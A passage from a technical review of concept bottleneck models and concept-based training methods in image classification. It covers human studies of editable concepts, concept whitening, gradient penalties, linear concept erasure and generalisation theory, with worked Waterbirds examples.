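An explanation should be most useful when the model is wrong, but the results for those cases are mixed. On emails that the model misclassified, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with the label only (p = .047). But people with editable concepts, who saw the same information, did not do significantly better than people with the label only. On sparrows that the model misclassified, accuracy inferred from the averages was about 69% for unaided people, 55% with the label only and 50% with fixed concepts. These differences were not significant, but they are no evidence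 that seeing the concepts protected people from bad advice.

### What people did with the controls

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never changed one (31 of 87 on emails and 30 of 86 on sparrows). Those who did mostly changed values that were wrong. Counting all participants, including those who changed nothing, people switched 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the correct ones on sparrows, and 22% and 9% on emails.

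So even when the concepts were clearly visible, people left two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. The label predictor identified all 59 test photographs of the two species when given the true concept labels, so an oracle would have scored 100%, compared with 83% for people using the same controls.

Changing a concept made no significant difference to accuracy on emails. On sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed at least one concept and 79% when they hadn't (p < .001). When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a concept, the editable group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79% (p = .049).

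That comparison is the main evidence that editable concepts are better than a plain label, but people who click on concepts may simply be more motivated. Excluding those who didn't click removes unmotivated people from the group with editable concepts, while equally unmotivated people remain in the label-only group because they had nothing to click. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable improvement on emails.

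The reply is weaker than it sounds. Leaving out inactive people raised the odds of a right answer on sparrows from about 1.4 to 1.9 times those of the label-only group. On emails, they rose from about 1.15 to 1.4 times, but the difference from that group was still not statistically significant. Motivation may also matter more for unfamiliar birds than for emails that people already know how to judge.

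A comparison among only the people who changed at least one concept during the sparrow study is more convincing. Their odds of a correct answer were nearly three times as high on the birds where they made a change, after allowing for differences between people and between birds. A person's general motivation can't explain that difference, but changes in their attention from one bird to the next might. A cleaner experiment would instruct a random half of the participants to check every concept.

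Bogani and colleagues' suggestion that editing helps people resist the model's mistakes is also uncertain. Their results are better evidence that editing helps people accept the model's correct advice. Leaving out inactive people raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on the birds that the model got wrong, and from 89% to 91% on those it got right. Because the model was right on eight birds in ten, the smaller rise contributed more to the overall gain (about 1.6 points, against 1.0). The active group's only significant advantage over the label-only group was also on birds that the model got right (p = .031).

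The sparrow study excluded 38% of the people recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. To even out the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people fully at random after the first 400. Restricting the analysis to those 400 did not change the results.

### How many concepts can a person check?

Six concepts is far fewer than the 112 in the standard bird model. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested how people cope with longer lists. In the study, 125 online workers marked which concepts were present in photographs of scenes, then guessed which of four labels a model had predicted. Three groups saw concepts, and a fourth relied on example images for each label instead.

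| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Correct guesses of the model's label | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

With 32 concepts, people took more than twice as long as with eight and missed over 40% of the concepts that were there. Their guesses about the model were barely better than those of people who had only seen examples. When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

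Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit reflects participants' stated preferences, since their accuracy at guessing the label hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The study measured how well people predict a model's output, which is different from making a good decision with its help. The recognition figures matter most for concept correction, because a user who misses three or four in every ten concepts present will leave many errors uncorrected and may introduce new ones.

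### Games and skin lesions

Earlier studies of decisions had more hopeful results, but with much smaller groups. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) gave people concept-based explanations of a game-playing program's moves. In Connect 4, for example, an explanation might be that a move creates three in a row. The explanations significantly improved people's play.

As Bogani and colleagues point out, the study tested the explanations as a teaching tool. Participants played alone, then with support, then alone again, and the researchers measured the improvement between the two unaided sessions. Each condition had 15 people, and participants could not edit concepts. The program also wasn't a CBM, so the result is weak evidence about whether a bottleneck helps people make decisions while they are using it.

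Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people edit a concept bottleneck model's concepts. In their larger study, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from either an accurate or a less accurate model. Showing the concepts improved players' choices compared with showing the recommended move alone (p = .042, one-tailed). Players advised by the accurate model chose the best move 91.0% of the time when they saw the concepts and 84.6% when they didn't. Players who edited concepts did not do significantly better than those who could edit them but didn't (p = .195).

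In the other study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. Seven of them changed concepts a total of 93 times, and only 14 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Accuracy was 78.6% for those who made changes and 78.0% for those who didn't. Every participant could edit the concepts, so the study can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of the model's diagnosis.

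Human corrections usually made the concept values more accurate, but they mostly did not improve the model's answers, except for the less accurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suggest this is because people and models rely on different concepts. The interface may also be partly responsible, because participants used a sliding scale to set yes-or-no concepts, and about two thirds of the changes in Blackjack looked more like experiments with the model than corrections.

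The Blackjack result conflicts with Bogani and colleagues' finding that showing people the concepts did not significantly improve their decisions compared with showing the label alone. The later studies deserve more weight because they had at least 85 people in each group, compared with 13 in the Blackjack study, and used classification tasks closer to what CBMs are for.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images more accurately when an AI system explained its diagnoses in dermatological terms than when it gave no explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher. This suggests that experts can benefit from explanations in their own vocabulary, although the study did not test editable concepts.

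### When concepts are likely to help

Bogani and colleagues conclude that a CBM is most useful when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to identify, and users actively engage with them. This is sensible advice for choosing where to try one, but their two studies can't show which condition matters most, because the sparrow task was less familiar than the email task, had clearer concepts, and used pictures instead of text. Researchers could help separate these causes by testing, for example, an unfamiliar task with vague concepts.

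Conditions in the sparrow study were also easier than in most real uses. The researchers kept only photographs that showed all the relevant body parts, and they checked the concept labels by hand.

### Confidence and trust

People who could edit the concepts were more confident about the sparrows than people who worked alone (a median of 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6, p = .025), but not significantly more confident than people given only the label. Confidence in judging emails was similar in all four groups.

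Overall trust in the model was similar across the three supported groups in both studies. People who changed concepts gave lower ratings than the label-only group on one question, whether the system could do the task better than a novice. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5, against 4 in the label-only group, for emails, and 4 against 5 for sparrows.

By contrast, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations increased dermatologists' trust and confidence. But more trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. Furby and colleagues used agreement with the model as a proxy for trust. When doctors left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. Furby and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of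 over-trust. When doctors changed concepts, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Editing might have made them more careful, but they may also have edited concepts because they already disagreed.

A concept display can also lower trust in a correct answer by exposing errors behind it. *ReCAP* (2026), which studies models that consult concepts one at a time, found that 27.07% of the strongest existing method's correct diagnoses rested on at least one wrongly predicted concept. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, Bogani and colleagues found that concept errors tended to make people less willing to accept a correct label when the concepts were fixed, but not when people could edit them. The difference between the two conditions was significant (p = .042), but neither trend was significant by itself, so this is only a hint that being able to fix an error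 makes it less off-putting.

Some of the lost trust was probably justified. On test photographs of the two sparrows, the encoder's average F1 score for the concepts was only 0.62. Some boxes also had names that didn't match what the model had learned. The researchers had renamed the dataset's "brown crown" as "crested head", and told participants to look for a raised tuft of feathers. A participant could therefore disagree with the model even when the participant was right about the crest and the model was right about the colour of the head.

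## How can concepts shape training without a bottleneck?

Concepts can influence what a network learns even if its predictions don't have to pass through them. Such methods suit tasks where the concept list is too short to support a whole decision, or where people care more about how the trained network behaves than about reading its concept values.

A small model of the Waterbirds problem helps to compare these methods. Suppose a network summarises each photograph in two activations. The first, $a_1$, measures the bird's shape. It averages 1 for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The second, $a_2$, is 1 for a water background and $-1$ for land. The two kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 90% of the training photographs. The last layer computes a score

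$$s = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$$

and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. Training minimises the average squared difference between the score and the target, which is 1 for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds.

The best weights are 0.26 for shape and 0.59 for background, because the background is the less noisy clue. With these weights, the network recognises 99.9% of the waterbirds over water but only 11% of those on land.

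### An extra loss for predicting concepts

The simplest remedy is to make the network predict concepts as a side task. If $z$ is the list of activations in a shared layer, $f$ the part that predicts the answer and $k_j$ a small classifier for concept $j$, the loss is

$$L = L_Y\big(f(z), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(k_j(z), c_j\big)$$

Both terms update the layers that compute $z$, so the shared activations have to support the concepts as well as the answer. This is the multitask model that had the lowest error in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment.

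In the example, labels for "webbed feet" and "long beak" might train the shared layers to measure shape more reliably. If this cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, the best weights become 0.59 for shape and 0.33 for background, and accuracy on waterbirds on land rises from 11% to 81%. The labels give the network a better clue, but the loss never penalises the use of water. If the network learns to predict "webbed feet" from the water, it doesn't gain the better clue.

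Training with concept labels doesn't require anyone to know in advance which concept is spurious. This is an advantage over group DRO, which requires someone to identify the background as the problem and label it. But concept labels help only indirectly, whereas group labels mark exactly the photographs on which the network fails.

Without a bottleneck, users also can't correct the model's concept predictions. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) gives this as a reason to keep a concept layer.

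### Giving each concept its own axis

Predicting concepts accurately doesn't guarantee that the network stores them separately. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) added a concept loss to ResNet-18 and compared the activations for images of different concepts using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.74 with or without the concept loss.

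Their alternative, concept whitening, reduced it to 0.05. It replaces one of the network's normalisation layers with two operations. Whitening shifts and rescales the activations so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two are correlated:

$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. Rotating whitened data leaves it white, so the method is free to choose the rotation that best lines up the axes with the concepts:

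$$\max_{Q} \sum_j \operatorname{mean}_{x \in X_j}\; q_j^\top \psi(z(x)) \quad \text{subject to } Q^\top Q = I$$

Here $X_j$ is a set of example images for concept $j$, and the column $q_j$ of $Q$ is the axis assigned to that concept. Training updates the rest of the network in the usual way and adjusts the rotation once every 20 batches.

The concept examples can come from a different dataset, so nobody has to label concepts in the main training images. Chen and colleagues used cropped pictures of objects such as beds and airplanes to add concepts to networks that recognise scenes. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy on 365 kinds of scene was within 1 percentage point of the original for all four architectures tested. ResNet-50, for example, went from 54.7% to 54.9%.

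The axes must be perpendicular, which is awkward for concepts that occur together. If, after whitening, the "airplane" examples average $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the "sky" examples $(0.6, 0.8)$, the best rotation gives airplane the axis $(1, 0)$ and sky the axis $(0, 1)$, each 37° from the average of its examples. A typical airplane picture then scores 0.8 for airplane and 0.6 for sky. Chen and colleagues mention this pair and suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes. An axis can also fail to capture the concept it is named after. In an early layer, the images that scored highest for "airplane" were mostly white or grey objects on a blue background.

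Concept whitening makes a network's reliance on a concept easier to measure, but doesn't reduce it. If one axis represents "water", for example, a researcher could shuffle the values on that axis between images and see how much the loss rises. Group labels, by contrast, change the training objective.

Chen and colleagues' main experiments don't include a distribution shift, and any future test with one would need plain whitening as a control. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) tested whitening without concepts, on backbones including the vision transformer DINO ViT-B/16. It also combined whitening with methods that refit the last layer to correct for spurious correlations. Whitening improved accuracy averaged equally over the groups for two of these methods on Waterbirds, but slightly lowered it for one on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.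 The effect must come from how rescaling the activations changes training or regularisation, because an unregularised linear classifier trained to its optimum makes the same predictions with or without whitening.

### coop-CBM and its tests under shift

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou combine an auxiliary loss with pressure on the representation. Their model, coop-CBM, keeps a concept layer, and its final answer depends on the concepts alone. What sets it apart is the training loss. A second classifier, $h$, predicts the answer directly from the layer below the concepts, so the shared layers learn about the task without having to squeeze everything through the concept values:

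$$L = \alpha L_C + \beta L_Y\big(h(x), y\big) + L_Y\big(f(\hat{c}), y\big) + \gamma L_{COL}$$

The last term is the concept orthogonality loss:

$$L_{COL} = (1 - d_1) + \lambda \lvert d_2 \rvert$$

The loss term compares pairs of images in a batch. For each concept, $d_1$ collects the cosine similarities of pairs in which both images have the concept or both lack it, and $d_2$ collects those of pairs that differ on it. Training pushes $d_1$ towards 1 and $d_2$ towards 0. These goals can conflict because all the concepts share one activation vector per image. For example, two birds with black wings but different beaks have to be similar because of their wings and dissimilar because of their beaks. Even so, the term raised coop-CBM's concept accuracy on the birds from 93.9% to 97.3%.

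Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested three kinds of shift:

- **Spurious correlation.** They gave each bird species a background colour that appeared in 80% of its training images and 30% of its test images. On celebrity faces, the task was to tell men from women when blond hair was linked to women in training.
- **Image corruption.** They applied seven corruptions, such as noise, fog and snow, to birds, animals and images of tumour tissue.
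- **Noisy concepts.** They added noise to the concept labels, with the same noise level for every species in a group, so that the noise itself became a clue to the answer.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the shifted data.

| Model | Birds, new colours | Faces, hair shift | Birds, corrupted | Animals, corrupted | Tumours, corrupted | Birds, noisy concepts | Animals, noisy concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
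| Standard | 27.7 | 76.3 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 38.4 | – | – |
| Independent CBM | 30.9 | 76.2 | 62.3 | 78.4 | 36.6 | 69.7 | 80.1 |
| Sequential CBM | 30.8 | 76.1 | 61.8 | 78.2 | 36.3 | 69.6 | 80.3 |
| Joint CBM | 32.9 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 34.0 | 81.0 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 38.5 | 71.2 | 81.9 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 33.6 | 79.7 | 62.8 | 79.6 | 36.8 | 71.1 | 81.5 |
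| coop-CBM | 35.4 | 81.3 | 64.6 | 80.9 | 40.6 | 71.9 | 82.5 |
| coop-CBM with orthogonality loss | 36.2 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 81.5 | 40.9 | 72.7 | 83.2 |

The best evidence is in the first column, where the full model beats the standard one by 8.5 points, although it was 1.1 points behind when the colours were the same as in training. Its lead over the concept embedding model is about the size of the variation between runs, and its accuracy still falls from 85.8% to 36.2% when the colours change.

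The corruption results are weaker evidence of robustness. The full model led the standard one by 1.8 points on uncorrupted bird images (84.1% against 82.3%) and by 1.6 points on corrupted ones, so corruption reduced both models' accuracy by about the same amount. The tumour images show the same pattern, but on the animal images the full model's lead grew from 0.8 to 2.2 points. According to the abstract, the full model was more accurate than the standard model in every shift setting, but with altered contrast the standard model was slightly better on birds (53.4% against 53.3%).

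These comparisons also lack two important baselines. A plain multitask model is needed to tell whether the concept layer adds any benefit beyond that of the concept loss, and a method that uses group labels is needed to tell whether labelling 112 bird attributes was a better use of effort than labelling the background colour. The noisy-concept test also omits a standard model, which the noise would not have affected because it never uses the concept labels.

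### Telling the network which concept to ignore

If someone already knows that the background is misleading, the loss can penalise its use directly. Early versions penalised a network when its heatmaps showed that it relied on pixels a person had marked as irrelevant. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) introduced CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of computer-generated scenes on which this fails. In one class, every scene contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is grey in all the training images but has random colours in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on validation images, where the cube was also grey, and 70.3% on the test images. Training it to focus on the relevant objects raised test accuracy only to 70.8%, because the grey colour and the cube occupy the same pixels.

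Their own model converts each scene into a table of objects and attributes and predicts the class from the table, so it has a concept layer too. The correction again works through the loss:

$$L = L_Y + \lambda \sum_i r(A_i, \hat{e}_i)$$

Here $\hat{e}_i$ records how much each attribute contributed to the prediction for image $i$, $A_i$ is a person's feedback on which attributes should matter, and $r$ measures the disagreement. With this term, test accuracy rose from 81.7% to 91.3%, and from 91.0% to 95.0% on a version with seven classes.

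That feedback was generous because a simulated user supplied the true rule for every class. A person who can write those rules down needs the network only to recognise the objects. A more realistic test used a single instruction, never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. This implies that average accuracy on the other two classes fell from about 96% to 83%, so the instruction mostly shifted errors from one class to the others.

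Still, this approach can apply a rule about grey even though the training data contains no large cubes of another colour in that class. Group DRO cannot correct for this with group labels, because it can only give more weight to groups that occur in the training data.

### Penalising the gradient along a concept direction

Most networks have no table of attributes to write rules about. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore apply the penalty to a concept direction $v$ inside an ordinary network:

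$$L = L_Y + \lambda \big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_a f(a)$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations. Its dot product with the concept direction $v$ gives the response to a small increase in the concept, and the penalty pushes this response towards zero.

In the bird example, the score is linear, so its gradient is simply $(w_1, w_2)$. The background direction is $v = (0, 1)$, and the penalty becomes $\lambda w_2^2$. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives two equations:

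$$2w_1 + 0.8w_2 = 1, \qquad 0.8w_1 + (1 + \lambda)w_2 = 0.8$$

The 2 is the average of $a_1^2$, and each 0.8 is how often background and bird agree minus how often they disagree (90% minus 10%). The table gives the solutions. The boundary is the line in the $a_1$, $a_2$ plane where the score is zero.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Angle between boundary and background axis | Waterbirds over water recognised | Waterbirds on land recognised |
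|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 66° | 99.9% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 30° | 94% | 66% |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 5° | 86% | 82% |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0° | 84% | 84% |

As the penalty grows, the boundary turns until it is parallel to the background axis, so that changing the background cannot move a photograph across the boundary. Group DRO would reach the same final weights here, so the penalty gives no better accuracy when both methods have all the labels they need.

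The result depends on having the right direction $v$. If $v$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$, a very large penalty would allow only weights proportional to $(0.8, -0.6)$. The network would then treat water as evidence against a waterbird and recognise only 60% of the waterbirds over water. This mistake is easy to make because the water photographs also contain more waterbirds, so subtracting the average activations of all the land photographs from those of all the water photographs gives nearly this direction. Comparing only photographs of the same kind of bird avoids the problem.

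Dreyer and colleagues found another weakness in the usual method of finding concept directions, which uses the weights of a linear classifier. These weights give the direction that best separates two sets of activations, which isn't always the direction that leads from one set to the other. They added artefacts to images and measured how the activations changed. The classifier directions had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the average change, compared with above 0.9 for a direction based on the covariance between activations and concept labels.

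They then tested the penalty on four tasks in which the network had learned to use an irrelevant feature. The table gives EfficientNet-B0's accuracy, first on clean images and then on images containing the feature. The last column is for a method that suppresses the direction at test time but does not train the network to work without it.

| Task and irrelevant feature | No correction | Gradient penalty | Suppression at test time |
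|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, brightness | 78.2 / 44.3 | 77.6 / 70.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 |
| Skin lesions, hidden pixel pattern | 84.2 / 62.9 | 78.7 / 75.6 | 19.7 / 29.6 |
| ImageNet, timestamp | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 70.8 | 74.1 / 54.6 |
| Hair colour, shirt collar | 96.6 / 58.3 | 92.0 / 77.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 |

The penalty recovered much of the lost accuracy in every case, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 5.5 points. It can also apply to one class at a time, so a network can learn to ignore timestamps when it identifies a fish but still use similar features to recognise a digital clock.

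The method needs a name for the unwanted concept and a set of images labelled for its presence, but no outlines of where it appears. Group DRO uses the same information to define its groups, but it needs a group label for every training image, while a sample of labelled images may be enough to fit a direction. Dreyer and colleagues' main comparison leaves out methods that use group labels. Three of their four irrelevant features were artificial, which makes them easier to isolate than a natural background.

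Every layer up to the one with the direction has to stay frozen during the correction. Otherwise the direction could shift, and the penalty would apply to the wrong one. The penalty therefore corrects a network that is already trained, and the earlier layers still detect the timestamp.

### Projecting a direction out

A researcher can also delete a concept's direction from the activations instead of discouraging the model from using the concept. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this prevents every linear classifier from beating a constant guess about the concept if, and only if, the average activations become the same for images with and without the concept. Intuitively, a linear classifier's average score depends only on the average activations, so when these match, both sets of images have the same average score.

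Let $d$ be the difference between the two averages. Any linear edit that removes the concept in this sense has to send $d$ to zero. The plain projection $h - (h \cdot v)v$, with $v$ pointing along $d$, does so, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary. The edit with the smallest average squared change takes their covariance $\Sigma$ into account:

$$h' = h - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\, d$$

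In the bird example, the water photographs average $(0.8, 1)$ and the land photographs $(-0.8, -1)$, so $d = (1.6, 2)$. The overall mean is zero and the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which gives $d^\top \Sigma^{-1} = (0, 2)$. Take a typical waterbird on land, $h = (1, -1)$. The numerator is $-2$ and the denominator is 4, so the edit subtracts $-0.5 \times (1.6, 2)$ and the result is $(1.8, 0)$. The average squared change over all the photographs is 1.64, compared with 2.17 for the plain projection.

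The next table shows the results of applying the edit to a typical photograph of each kind. The last column shows the results of removing a different direction, $(0, 2)$, which is the difference between water and land among birds of the same kind.

| Photograph | Before | Overall difference removed | Same-bird difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird over water | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (1, 0) |
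| Waterbird on land | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Landbird on land | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Landbird over water | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The edit in the third column meets the condition because both backgrounds now average zero ($0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 1.8 = 0$). But among waterbirds, 0.2 still indicates water and 1.8 land. The edit has also removed most of the difference between the common kinds of photograph. A classifier that uses the sign of the remaining number recognises 58% of the waterbirds over water, down from 99.9%.

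He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When a concept and the answer are associated, no edit can hide the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each class while leaving any linear signal for the answer. The edit in the last column hides the background within each class and keeps the bird's shape. A classifier could still guess the background, but only from the kind of bird. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a variant called SPLINCE as also preserving the covariance with the task label. SPLINCE can't avoid the conflict in this example, because removing the overall difference leaves only one number per photograph, and rescaling that number doesn't restore the lost information.

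Linear removal has other limits. If the activation is 2 or $-2$ for water, equally often, and always 0 for land, both backgrounds average zero. No linear classifier can then tell them apart, but a network that squares the activation can. The guarantee also covers only the images used to compute the averages. If the earlier layers keep training, they can move the information elsewhere, and the direction must be recomputed. *LEACE* addresses part of this by erasing the concept at every layer in turn.

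Removing a concept without retraining can sharply reduce a network's accuracy. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, suppressing the concept's direction at test time reduced EfficientNet's accuracy on clean skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%. On VGG-16, an older network, suppression worked about as well as the gradient penalty when the concept was brightness or a timestamp. The later layers were trained on activations that contained the concept, and how much their performance suffers without it seems to vary from network to network.

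### Removal on newer vision models

Recent tests mostly edit the activations of a large pretrained model without retraining it, so they are weaker evidence about removing concepts during training. In one study, He and colleagues tested four general vision models on 85 pairs of facial attributes. After they removed the overall difference in activations between images with and without the concept, it was still detectable within classes in all four models. They also studied chest x-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. Removing the difference within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost by removing the overall difference.

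*No Training Wheels* (2025) likewise computes a direction from images of the same class with different confounding features, then removes that direction when the model is used. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy on several datasets, including Waterbirds, with little effect on average accuracy.

For CLIP, a person may be able to describe the unwanted concept in words instead of labelling it in images. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's image representation into 50 concepts and uses text descriptions to help find the spurious ones. Removing the background concepts raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. On wildlife camera photographs, accuracy rose from 6.2% to only 18.8%. The model had not been trained on either task, so its initial accuracy was low.

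*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) switches off sparse autoencoder features that are more active, on average, in images with the spurious cue than in images without it. This rule again uses the overall difference, so on a dataset like Waterbirds it can also select features of the waterbirds themselves. The researchers tune the selection threshold for worst-group accuracy on validation data, which offers some protection but requires group labels.

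Fitting the within-class edits requires images labelled with both the class and the concept, which amounts to group labels too. Someone who has such labels for the whole training set and can retrain the network could use group DRO instead. Projection makes more sense when retraining takes too much compute, or when many tasks share one backbone. Direct comparisons on the same network are still scarce, partly because the two lines of work use different models. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, compares its method with group DRO and several other robustness methods, but its image experiments use ResNet-50, an architecture from 2015.

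## When should learning concepts improve generalisation, in theory?

Better generalisation can mean that a model needs fewer training examples to do well on new data from the same distribution, or that it stays accurate when the distribution changes. Concept labels can reduce the number of examples a model needs without making it more robust to a change in distribution.

### Learning from fewer examples

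Koh and colleagues analysed a simple case in which every relationship is linear. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers with equal variances. Each of the $k$ concepts is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus more noise:

$$c = xB + \epsilon_C, \qquad y = cb + \epsilon_Y$$

Here $B$ and $b$ contain the true weights. The noise in each concept has variance $\sigma_C^2$, and the noise in the answer has variance $\sigma_Y^2$.

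They compared an independently trained bottleneck with a standard linear regression from $x$ to $y$. A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor from $x$. As the number of training examples $n$ grows, the ratio of the two excess errors approaches a limit that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \le \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

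With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$, the bound is $0.11 / 1.1 = 0.10$ when the concepts have little noise ($\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$), so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error. When the concepts are very noisy ($\sigma_C^2 = 10$), the bound rises to $10.01 / 11 \approx 0.91$ and the benefit nearly disappears.

The standard model estimates 1,000 weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is roughly $d(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)/n$, or 0.11 with 10,000 examples and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$. The bottleneck's encoder also estimates weights for 1,000 inputs, but from concept labels that don't contain the answer's noise. Only the label predictor's 10 weights depend on the noisier answers, so the bottleneck's excess error is about 0.011.

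The result assumes that the columns of $B$ are perpendicular and have length 1, that $b$ has length 1, and that the concept set is complete. It also assumes that each half of the bottleneck trains on its own $n$ examples. If the standard model trained on all $2n$, the ratios would double to about 0.20 and 1.82, and the bottleneck would do worse than the standard model with the noisy concepts.

Both excess errors shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, so the bottleneck needs less data to learn but doesn't end up more accurate. The knee task resembles the favourable case because it has 10 concepts for a whole x-ray, and a bottleneck needed about a quarter as much data as a standard model on that task.

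The bound doesn't apply under distribution shift because the test inputs come from the training distribution. The same limit applies to the bound that Galliamov and colleagues derived for their penalised models. Results for bottlenecks also don't necessarily extend to other ways of using concept labels. In *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, Hayashi and Sawada (2023) found that a bottleneck drastically changes the generalisation error in three-layer linear networks, while predicting concepts as a side task doesn't.

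### The invariance argument

The case for robustness depends on two conditions. The first is that the link from concepts to answer stays fixed, and the second is that the concept encoder $g$ still works on the new inputs:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid c) = P_{\text{train}}(y \mid c), \qquad g(x) \approx c$$

If both hold, the label predictor is as reliable for each combination of concept values as it was in training, whatever the background. Average accuracy can still change if difficult combinations become more common.

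Suppose a model has a single concept, "webbed feet", and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects them. In the training data, 95 of 100 waterbirds have webbed feet, and so do 5 of 100 landbirds. With a perfect encoder, the model is right 95% of the time. In training, 90% of the birds appear on the matching background. The table shows the model's accuracy under four changes, first with the encoder's concept values and then with the true ones.

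| Change | Encoder's values | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Only 10% of backgrounds match the bird | 95% | 95% |
| Only 50 of the 100 waterbirds have webbed feet | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Blur makes the encoder miss 40% of webbed feet | 77% | 95% |
| Only 10% of backgrounds match, and the encoder detects water instead of feet | 10% | 95% |

The first row shows the hoped-for robustness. In the second row, the new data include more birds such as herons, which changes the link from concept to answer, so even a perfect encoder doesn't help. In the last two rows, the link is unchanged but the encoder fails. The encoder in the last row would have seemed fairly good in training, because water and webbed feet agree in 86% of the training photographs.

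Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, describe the same two failures and add a third, an incomplete concept set, for which no label predictor works on both the old and the new data. They also built a method that adapts each part of a CBM separately, using unlabelled test images. Realigning the concept values helped most when the images had noise or similar damage, while refitting the label predictor was more important when the background had changed. This suggests that the changed backgrounds mainly broke the link from concepts to labels.

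This can happen when the background is one of the concepts. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), a linear CBM relied on background concepts to classify Waterbirds. Retraining it with only bird-related concepts raised its worst-group performance by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting the original model's background weights to zero without retraining made it a trivial predictor. Editing a model after training may therefore fail if the label predictor has learned to depend on the background.

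### Why sharing concepts across classes helps

An encoder can also learn to use the background, but this is harder when many classes share each concept. Suppose a dataset has 200 equally common species, each with its own background, and 20 of them have black wings. One species always appears on a forest path, so the correlation between that background and that species is 1. The correlation between the forest path and a concept shared by $m$ of $N$ species is

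$$r = \sqrt{\frac{N - m}{m(N - 1)}}$$

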